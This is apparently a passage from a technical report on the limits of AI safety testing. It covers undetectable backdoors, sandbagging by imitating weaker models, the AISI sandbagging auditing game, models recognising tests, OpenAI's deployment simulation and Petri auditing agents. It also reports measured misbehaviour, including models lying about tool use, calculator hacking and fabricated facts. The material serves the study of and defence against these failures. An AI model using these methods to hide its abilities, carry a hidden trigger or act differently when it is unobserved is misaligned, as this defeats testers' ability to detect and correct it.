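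Under these assumptions, no efficient tester without the secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help. Private randomness doesn't help either, because the model reacts only to inputs that the tester can't produce, not to predictions about the tester.

A long random password would work just as well as a signature against a tester who sees only inputs and outputs, and it wouldn't rely on any unproven assumption. The tester could never make enough guesses to find it. But someone who read the model's code could find a stored password, whereas the public key doesn't reveal any valid signature. Anyone who saw a password in use could also reuse it in other inputs, whereas a signature is valid for only one message.

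The signature construction does not hide its checking mechanism from someone who reads the code. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that even a full inspection can't reveal, unless the inspector can solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. They prove this for two simple kinds of neural network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The dishonest company trains the network on the client's own data with the prescribed method, but uses numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. A client could demand proof that the company carried out every training step correctly and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client must supply the random numbers or otherwise ensure that the company didn't choose them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) claims a similar result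 that is not limited to these networks.

### How many questions a rare trigger takes

A trigger that no one has protected with cryptography may turn up in a test by chance. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, calculates how long this takes. If a share q of test inputs contain the trigger, then m random inputs all miss it with probability

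(1 − q)^m ≈ e^(−qm).

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the chance of missing the trigger on every question has to be 1/20 or less, so the tester needs about 3/q questions, where q is the chance that a test input contains the trigger. If the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 questions. With 1,000 questions, the chance of finding it is only 9.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that the tester recognises the bad behaviour.

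Such a trigger can arise without anyone planting it. In one of Srivastava's examples, the tests of a self-driving car include very little snow, but a customer lives in a region where it snows on nearly every trip. Suppose a share d of real uses contain the trigger, and that the model always does harm when it sees the trigger and never otherwise. Srivastava compares this model with a safe one and proves that any method of estimating the rate of harm in use from m random test questions has an average error of at least

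(d/4)(1 − q)^m

for one of the two models. If half of all uses contain the trigger, and the tester asks 1,000 questions with q at 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 11 percentage points.

A slightly tighter argument doubles this bound. About 90 per cent of the time, the test results look the same for both models, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. The true rates of harm are 0 and 50 per cent, so the errors in that estimate add up to at least 50 points. On average, then, the errors for the two models add up to at least about 45 points, and the average error for at least one of them is about 23 points or more. Testers can reduce this error by making their inputs more like those in real use, which raises q.

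### Triggers chosen by a secret rule

An adaptive tester can follow up suspicious answers, which often saves many questions. Srivastava proves that this fails against some triggers. In the proof, a secret random rule makes each possible input a trigger with probability q, and the tester learns nothing about the next question from the results of earlier ones. Every new question therefore has the same chance q of hitting a trigger, however the tester chose it, so m questions find one with probability at most mq. For 1,000 questions and a q of 1 in 10,000, that is at most 10 per cent, hardly better than the 9.5 per cent for random questions.

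But the rule spreads triggers evenly over all possible inputs, so on average they are as rare in real use as in the test. The theorem's bound on the tester's error is also small, about 0.002 percentage points in this example. The theorem doesn't describe a model that passes an adaptive test and then misbehaves often.

Triggers can be rare in tests and common in use only if real inputs depend on the secret. Srivastava shows how this could happen with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to invert only for someone with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can put a trigger in every real input, while an efficient tester without it almost never finds one. The proof requires that the tester can't compute the function in the easy direction either. Otherwise the tester could make a trigger by choosing a value and applying the function to it, much as the verifier in the graph protocol makes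 its question by starting from the answer. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because the public key lets testers check signatures but not make them.

Ordinary inputs could activate these backdoors without an accomplice to supply the trigger if they contained something that testers can't produce in advance, such as another company's digital signature on a message dated after the model's release. Testers could replay old signed messages, but before the release they couldn't obtain one with such a date.

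Srivastava stresses that the theorems concern worst cases and don't show that ordinary training produces models like these.

### Checking each input as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task. The defender doesn't have to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, only whether a particular input triggers one. They describe the task as a game, for models that answer yes or no:

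1. The attacker chooses an original model and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives the opposite answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the original on at most a share e of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger. The defender can read the model's full description and must say which pair it is.

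The random draw is essential because an attacker who could choose the trigger could take two models that differ on some rare input and call either one the original. A defender could not then tell from the model or the input which of the two was backdoored.

A defender with unlimited time can collect the suspect model's answers to random inputs, find a rule that fits them, and use the rule to predict the answer to a suspicious input. A random sample seldom contains an input whose answer the attacker has changed, so the prediction usually matches the original model. The defender repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect model's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

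How well this works depends on how flexible the models are. Computer scientists measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which some model in the class produces every possible combination of yes and no answers. In a very flexible class, the answers to some inputs reveal little about the answers to others. By Christiano and colleagues' argument, the defender wins with probability of at least about

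1 − 15 × (VC dimension) × e.

If the dimension is 10 and the attacker changes one input in 100,000, the formula gives 99.85 per cent. If the dimension is 10,000, it guarantees nothing. For neural networks the dimension generally grows with the number of weights, and large language models have billions of them, so the guarantee applies only to extremely rare triggers. A trigger that requires a signature is rare enough, but detecting the backdoor would then take too long.

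Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, if one-way functions and a strong kind of obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation rewrites a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell it apart from other programs that behave identically. An attacker can use it to hide a backdoor from a defender who has both the program and the trigger.

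A model's structure can sometimes reveal a backdoor. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of questions about the input. If inputs are uniformly random, a small tree normally needs an unusually long chain to treat a few rare inputs differently. The defender can therefore check a suspicious input by counting the questions on its path, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, a richer class that is thought to be hard to learn.

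### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Users who can't find a trigger may still be able to make it harmless. Suppose a model is meant to multiply a number by 3 and return the remainder after division by 101. For 17 the right answer is 51, but 17 is a trigger and the model returns 0. A user who wants the answer for 17 picks a random number, say 40, and asks the model about 57 (17 + 40) and 40. The model correctly returns 70 and 19, and the user subtracts 19 from 70 to get 51.

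Each question, taken alone, is a uniformly random number, so a backdoor that affects a share e of inputs can spoil the result at most 2e of the time, or about 2 per cent here. The user can repeat the procedure and take the most common answer, but never learns whether the model had a backdoor. This is a different use of private randomness, since it hides which answer the user wants. It works only if the model can't connect the two questions.

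Christiano and colleagues summarise 2024 work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, who designed efficient ways to get answers that are accurate on average from a possibly backdoored model, using only its inputs and outputs. These methods apply to functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For another class of functions with special mathematical structure, the researchers can build an entire clean model. Requests to a chatbot have no such exact structure. Rewording a request at random might destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording, but not one that depends on the subject.

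A cruder method is to add random noise to the input and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this disables any backdoor triggered by changes much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger changes, and more noise makes ordinary answers less accurate.

Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The new network has enough redundancy that altering any single weight doesn't affect its output. The proof doesn't cover other changes, such as adding noise to all the weights at once.

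### Imitating a weaker model

A model can hide an ability just by answering as a weaker model would. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, also a single-author preprint, derives what testers can conclude about such a model from the distinctions that the testers and the model can each draw.

In Mahran's worked example, there are 20 solutions to a problem, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The tester looks only at final answers. It sends the model a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer. A model that also reads the reasoning can pass by always returning a valid solution with that answer. A model that ignores the reasoning can give the same replies, so the tester can't tell the two models apart. But a model that misreads every 8 as a 3 gives the same reply to solutions ending in 3 and in 8, and that reply must be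 wrong for one of them.

The general theorem likewise shows that passing a test sets a lower limit on how finely a model distinguishes inputs, but no upper limit. A model that makes every distinction its tester makes can behave as if it made no others, and can pass any test the tester can grade. A model that misses one of those distinctions will fail if the tester asks about both of the inputs it confuses.

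More perceptive testers raise the minimum but don't remove the problem. If another tester also checks the reasoning, the model hiding its ability can keep returning valid solutions, and it will then fail whenever the original reasoning was flawed, just like the model that can't read reasoning. A tester who sees only behaviour can't detect an exact imitation, but can detect an inexact one by asking a question where the two models' replies differ and noticing the difference. Even then, the tester has to know how the weaker model really behaves, because any pattern of answers could come from some honest model.

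Treating poor results as a sign of concealment can be worse than guessing. In the example, it would lead a tester to accuse the model that misreads 8 as 3 and clear the one that hides what it can read. Mahran recommends including weak models that hide nothing whenever researchers test a method for detecting concealment, to measure how often it wrongly flags them.

The theorem shows that a suitable way of answering exists, but not that a model could compute it, would know enough about its tester, or would use it. Telling inputs apart also requires much less ability than doing a task. As Mahran acknowledges, a program that copies its input passes the matching test perfectly without understanding anything.

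### What changes if the model has memory

Mahran assumes that a model's reply depends only on the current input as the model perceives it, so the same input always gets the same reply. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, but this only slightly weakens the theory. A model that confuses two inputs and answers at random passes on both with probability at most 1/4. If the tester asks about each input m times, this bound falls to 4^-m.

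Memory is a more serious exception, because agents and chatbots often have a record of earlier questions. If a model can't tell 3 from 8 but knows that the tester always asks about 3 first, it can answer 3 and then 8 and pass every time, so the theorem about failure no longer holds. If the tester asks about each number once in random order, the model's chance of passing is 1/2, compared with 1/4 without memory. But if the tester tosses a secret coin before each of 20 questions to decide which of the two inputs to send, the model passes with a probability of about one in a million, with or without memory. This is the same calculation as in the graph protocol, so testers can restore the result about failure by using private randomness.

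The conclusion about passing still holds for a model with memory, because such a model can always answer as if it had none. Memory might even make its imitation of a weaker model more convincing by keeping its mistakes consistent. Within a single conversation, testers can treat everything said so far as part of the input, so the assumption of no memory holds again. If an agent saves notes in one session and reads them in another, testers can do this only if they can see the notes, so it is safer to start each session with a clean copy of the agent.

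### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well people could catch sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team of three or four people prepared five models and a set of tests with clear right answers. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, the blue team also had a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

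Two of the five models were sandbaggers. The red team had trained them, from the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to do badly on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points to prove that the model had the ability. The other three models could score no more than 5 points below the model they came from. To confuse the blue team, the red team could give any of the five models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

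In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team had 40 person-hours to read transcripts and try different prompts. This mostly worked, although the team missed one sandbagger. In the final game, it had 160 person-hours and could also use probes, which are simple classifiers that here looked for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. The team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than coin tosses would do on average.

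The black-box methods failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers on the outputs of a weaker model, which made them harder to detect than models trained to behave as if they had been told to underperform. It also helped to train them on the weaker model's probabilities for each possible next word, not only on the words it chose. Mahran's theory would predict this failure. But a trained imitation is only approximate, so the game shows only that one team didn't find the differences in the time it had.

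### Looking inside

The probes did better than the black-box methods, and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests. But double negatives also set them off, and the blue team had trouble deciding how high a reading should count as suspicious. After the game, the teams tried further methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features. Some of these methods looked promising, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

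A negative probe result proves little, because the probe may give the same reading for two different internal states. Mahran points out that this is the same limitation that outside testing has.

Srivastava is more optimistic, and calculates how many samples of real use a tester needs to estimate the rate of harm with an imperfect probe. However, the formula meant to correct for the probe's mistakes is wrong in general. Suppose 10 per cent of uses contain a trigger, the model does harm on all of those and no others, and the probe is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not there is a trigger. The formula then gives a rate of harm on triggered inputs of 56 per cent, when the true rate is 100 per cent. The preprint's sample sizes depend on this formula, so they aren't reliable.

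### Training the model to show its ability

Training was the most effective method in the auditing game. Training on a single correct answer to one question from a test restored both sandbaggers to full performance on that test. Taylor and colleagues allowed the blue team up to 16 such answers, which came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. Training a model on tests where it wasn't sandbagging did not work, and neither did training it not to refuse requests.

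One example can't teach a model chemistry, so a large improvement suggests that it already knew the chemistry. But some of the honest models improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. This matters less to a tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after training is the better estimate whatever caused the rise. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting to detect it.

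The result is compatible with the theorems. Mahran's theorem applies to a fixed model, and training produces a different one. The red team also didn't give its models the protection against gradient descent that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to break than sandbagging that a model has worked out through its own reasoning, and they tested only ten models with one blue team. The method also requires correct answers to the test, which may not exist for tasks that neither the testers nor any model they trust can do. Testers can correct a sandbagger by showing it better answers than the poor ones it gives to ordinary test questions. This is much less useful against a backdoor, because a backdoored model already answers those questions well when the trigger is absent.

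Adding noise to a model's weights doesn't require any correct answers. Mahran summarises experiments by Tice and colleagues in which models told to underperform scored significantly higher at some level of noise in all 17 combinations of model and test, while models already doing their best got worse. The noise probably disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the ability. Tice and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker on harder tasks, where the ability may be as fragile as the underperformance.

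Testers can also compare a model's answers with evidence that it doesn't control. Mahran proves that if a model can falsify only one source of evidence, and the tester checks the sources against one another, the model can hide only what all the other sources miss. For example, if a model scores like a beginner on programming tests while the company's records show it fixing difficult bugs every day, testers know that the score is too low, even if they never find out what makes the model underperform.

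## Making a test look like ordinary use: OpenAI's deployment simulation

A model can behave differently in a test only if something in its input differs from ordinary use. A tester who can't find a hidden trigger can therefore try to remove the differences. Cryptographers use a similar idea to define secure encryption. An eavesdropper who can't tell the encryption of one message from that of another can't act on a message's content. Likewise, making a test hard to tell from ordinary use limits how far a model's behaviour in use can depart from its behaviour in the test. OpenAI has tried to do this by testing new models on real conversations.

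### How far behaviour can differ

Suppose test inputs and real inputs come from two distributions, and the total variation distance between them is t. Let b(x) be the probability that the model does some particular thing, such as misleading its user, when it receives input x. This probability is the same in the test and in use, provided that x includes everything the model can observe. Then

rate in test − rate in use = sum over all x of [P_test(x) − P_use(x)] × b(x).

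The sum is largest when b(x) is 1 for every input that is more common in the test than in use and 0 for every other input. It then equals t, by the definition of total variation distance. Swapping test and use gives the same limit in the other direction, so the two rates cannot differ by more than t. The model's intentions don't matter, because b can be any function of the input.

An example in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that a model can reach this limit. A simulated agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails mark the safe path in every test layout, but in only half of the layouts in use. If the layouts are otherwise alike, t is 0.5. An agent that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing will take it half the time in use but never in the test. Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit from how much information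 the input gives about the setting. Even a hundredth of a bit allows a difference of up to about 12 percentage points.

The test can differ from real use in ways that no practical program could detect. If the model's behaviour differed by more than t between the two settings, and the tester had a quick way to recognise that behaviour, the model and the tester's grader together would form a program that could tell the settings apart. So if no program of that size can tell them apart with an advantage above t, the limit still holds.

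In a conversation, the tester also has to imitate how a user or a tool would respond to each of the model's replies. Suppose that each imitated message is within a distance s of the real one, whatever has happened so far. Replacing the real messages with imitations one at a time changes the rate of any behaviour by at most s each time. For N messages after the opening, the limit is therefore

t + Ns.

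If the opening is real, a slightly tighter limit is 1 − (1 − s)^N. For an agent that makes 300 tool calls, each with s = 0.001, the rate of a given behavior could still differ by up to 26 percentage points.

Small differences from ordinary use add up across separate questions in the same way. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) uses the rule that the distance between two sets of N independent samples is at most N times the distance for one sample. A model that sees many test questions in one session may therefore recognise the test even if each question looks ordinary, which is another reason to start a new session for each question.

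### Measuring how recognisable a test is

No one can calculate t for real chatbot inputs, because there are too many possible inputs, but a detector that tells tests from ordinary use gives a lower bound on t. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models can tell the two apart. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between test chats, real chats, test sessions with agents and real sessions with agents. They asked nine models, in five wordings, whether each transcript came from a test.

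They report the results as an AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83 overall.

The curve shows what happens as the detector's threshold changes. If the detector flags a share x of real transcripts, it can flag at most x + t of the test transcripts. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this to relate AUC to total variation distance:

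AUC ≤ 1/2 + t − t²/2.

Rearranging gives

t ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

For an AUC of 0.83, t is at least 0.42. By the same reasoning, at some threshold Gemini 2.5 Pro must flag a share of the tests at least 42 percentage points higher than the share of real transcripts it flags. A model that behaved well when its score was above that threshold and badly when it was below would misbehave at least 42 percentage points more often in real use than in the tests. Needham and colleagues' tests therefore couldn't, by themselves, rule out a difference of that size.

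The newest of those models date from 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 more recent or comparable models on 746 transcripts and found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

| Detector and material | AUC | t is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all transcripts (Needham) | 0.83 | 0.42 |
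| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent sessions (Needham) | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Human reviewers, chats (Needham) | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Human reviewers, agent sessions (Needham) | 0.996 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all transcripts (Li and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Some newer models recognise simulated scenarios even more easily. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied automated audits, in which one AI model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools. They showed the tested model an audit transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the audit 2 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 1 per cent. The share of pairs judged correctly plays the same role as AUC in the formula, so t is at least 0.80 and 0.86 respectively. But there were few real transcripts, and 20 of them came from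 WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models may partly have recognised that the audits were a different kind of task.

The same problem affects the other measurements. Li and colleagues found that 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores for real transcripts came from which model had written the replies. Every judge rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of other models. A detector may therefore score well partly by recognising a writing style. All these models also read finished transcripts and answered a direct question, so the results show what they can recognise when asked, not how often they consider the question during a task.

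A large t is sometimes unavoidable. A test of how a model handles dangerous requests must contain far more of them than ordinary traffic does. The useful comparison is then between dangerous requests in the test and those in use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) similarly distinguishes suspicion aroused by the task from suspicion aroused by the test environment. If the same tasks occur in real use, they will arouse suspicion there too, so the test can still be representative.

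### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to reduce t is to use real inputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They published the method in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, after automatically removing identifying information. It keeps each conversation up to a randomly chosen user message and discards the rest.
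2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't already track.
4. OpenAI fixes a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and measures how often it occurs. These rates are its forecasts.
5. After release, it applies the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

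Suppose a user asked an older model for help with a spreadsheet, received an answer and then reported an error. The new model sees this conversation and replies to the user's last message. The user never sees the reply, so the simulation doesn't show what would have happened next. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to falsely claiming to be working in the background.

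### How accurate the forecasts were

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For example, GPT-5.2 lied about its use of tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that the rate would rise to 198 with GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. But the simulation forecast that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000, and they instead rose to 322.

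Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts from past conversations where a model misbehaved. For the kinds of forbidden content that both methods covered, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the usual test did so in 7.

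A forecaster can also do well by predicting that rates of misbehaviour won't change. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would beat this simple rule, but the results didn't support it. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average by the registered measure. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it did better for 8. That comparison favours the simulation, however, because it includes only cases where the rate changed a lot, which are the ones the simple rule predicts badly.

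The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than the difficult prompts do is also weaker than it appears from the p-value of 0.047. The researchers corrected errors in the inputs after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation. They also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, although they finalized the new forecasts before looking at the data used to check them.

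The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of the forecasting errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same, any mismatch with the real replies had to come from the technical set-up. Differences in the set-up explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real set-up, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The suspected main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service, which OpenAI says it has since fixed.

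The audit in the third step is harder to assess. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running the simulation then. But calculator hacking is only one example, and it is a fairly common kind of misbehaviour.

### Whether the model notices

Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript was real traffic or a test. The copies classified 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.12 per cent of simulated ones and between 98.9 and 100 per cent of those from OpenAI's traditional tests. The giveaways were often simple, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

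Written reasoning showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and 0.076 per cent of simulated ones, compared with 62 per cent of samples from tests for scheming.

These results show that t is at least 0.93 for the traditional tests, since the detector flagged them at a rate at least 93 percentage points higher than it flagged real conversations. For the simulation, they show only that t is at least 0.003. They set no upper limit on t, because a better detector might find a difference that GPT-5.2 missed, or a model might conceal what it recognises. Li and colleagues point out that no one has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

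This was also an easy case for the simulation, because GPT-5.2 had written both the earlier replies and the new ones. A new model has to continue another model's conversation, and might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, the original writer still affected how real the conversation looked.

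### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on files, programs and websites that may have changed since. OpenAI also can't let an unreleased model repeat the work on live systems, because the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees worked with Codex.

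The simulator could consult the original session, so it could give the same reply to a command that had already been run there. It also had a copy of the code from the time, records of other tool calls, and read-only access to network services. To test the simulator's realism, OpenAI showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of a session and asked it to pick the real one. This second copy chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them, which is barely better than guessing.

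That is a good result, but long sessions give the model many chances to notice a mistake in the simulation. In December 2026, OpenAI warned that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that an environment is artificial, even when the task came from a real user. For example, a tool might list a file and later report that it doesn't exist. OpenAI therefore plans to keep checking the forecasts against behaviour in live use.

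### What the sample leaves out

The simulation is poor at finding rare failures. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million, and it can't reveal a trigger absent from the sample. For GPT-5.4, with about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. Even this assumes the audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times. Testers could oversample risky conversations and then adjust the estimated rates, but they would first have to know which conversations are risky.

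Privacy rules also narrow the sample. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats and API use. They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The forecasts may not apply to the excluded uses.

Use also changes after release. People find new tasks for a more capable model, and new features and world events change what they ask. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may have caused some of the weekly variation. Recent conversations are likely to give better forecasts, but no sample collected before release can contain later news, and a model could treat such news as proof of real use.

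Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private data, and they usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which some of the grading prompts require. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from WildChat instead of the private data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still right about which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time. Public conversations may therefore be good enough for a rough comparison of chatbots, but there is no similar evidence for agents.

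### Scenarios built from real transcripts

Anthropic also starts from real work, but uses it to build test scenarios. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company seeds scenarios with transcripts of its own internal use and runs them on realistic infrastructure. A tester can add something that rarely occurs in ordinary work, such as an exposed password, which makes these scenarios better than an unaltered sample for studying rare situations. But the addition may reveal the test, and the results don't show how often such situations arise. A developer needs both methods because they answer different questions.

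Kumari reports that Anthropic considers realistic tests insufficient, because models may recognise tests more often than researchers can measure. Anthropic also relies on methods such as monitoring models after release, which doesn't require a convincing test.

Testers can also use computing power to make an invented scenario more realistic. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the most realistic version goes into the conversation. This raised the rate at which Opus 4.8 preferred the audit to the real transcript from 2 to 7 per cent, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 10 to 26 per cent. Running the tested model inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, also helped, but only slightly with the newest models. Even at 7 per cent, t is at least 0.63.

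Greater realism also changed what the audits tested. The scenarios became more gradual and less blunt, and they drifted from their original purpose. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harmful requests hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic actions because the situations that provoked them had disappeared. If a model's score changes when a test is made more realistic, the cause may therefore be a change in what the scenarios tempt the model to do, as well as the model no longer recognising the test.

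### Changing the model instead of the test

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lists two approaches besides making tests more realistic. Developers can limit what a model learns about tests during training, or suppress its awareness of being tested.

The first approach would make models worse at recognising particular tests but is unlikely to be enough. OpenAI's o3 came to reason more about graders during training that included no alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell tests from real use even before the model was trained as an assistant, and more accurately afterwards. A model trained without articles about AI tests could still learn many of the other differences between tests and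 real use.

Researchers usually suppress awareness by steering, which means finding a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from deployment and pushing the activity towards the pattern for deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests steering on a model that researchers had trained to add type hints, which are labels in Python code, only during evaluations. Steering the model towards deployment made it add fewer type hints. The researchers could check that this was the right effect because they knew how the model was supposed to behave in each setting. Testers don't know this in advance for an ordinary model.

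Removing only what a model writes about being tested is a weaker measure. In Apollo Research's experiments, models did more covert harm without this written reasoning. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. The effects may be small because the models recognise tests without writing that down. In the six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined, more than 93.9 per cent of responses showed no written awareness, although the models' internal activity distinguished tests from ordinary use.

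Another disadvantage of steering as evidence for a release decision is that the public won't use the steered model. If the steered model misbehaves more, it may have stopped recognising the test, or the steering may have damaged something else, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Testers can check for this by applying random changes of the same strength and by steering the model on real conversations, where suppressing only test awareness should make little difference. If behaviour changes in those conversations too, they can't attribute the test result to awareness alone.

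## Testers that adapt: Petri and other auditing agents

Replayed conversations rarely contain unusual situations, so developers also search for failures. They increasingly use auditing agents for this, which choose each step after seeing the tested model's last response. The best-documented example is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic says it has used Petri to test every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

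### How a Petri audit works

A person first writes a seed instruction, which tells the auditor what to try. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor has to play a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it, and see whether the tested model supports the user's destructive plans. The audit then proceeds in turns:

1. The auditor writes the tested model's general instructions, invents any tools the scenario needs and sends the first message. Here, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night.
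2. The tested model replies or calls a tool. The tools aren't real, so the auditor makes up their results.
3. The auditor reads the response and decides what to send next. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. When the conversation ends, a third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for each of several kinds of behaviour, citing particular messages.

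Rolling back is the same operation as rewinding a prover, and only the auditor remembers the abandoned branch. If the model urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back, leave out any mention of the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The judge must then decide whether the softer request still contained enough warning signs to make helping a failure, since helping with an ordinary road trip isn't one.

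Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a trial on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models were used in turn as auditor and judge, with unequal reliability. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the tested model in about 10 per cent of its audits. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores mean little, because only a minority of the seed instructions are meant to elicit any given behaviour. It considers comparisons between models generally informative.

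### The realism filter and later versions

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a realism filter. A separate model checks the auditor's messages before the tested model sees them and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions to add concrete details and make opportunities to misbehave less obvious.

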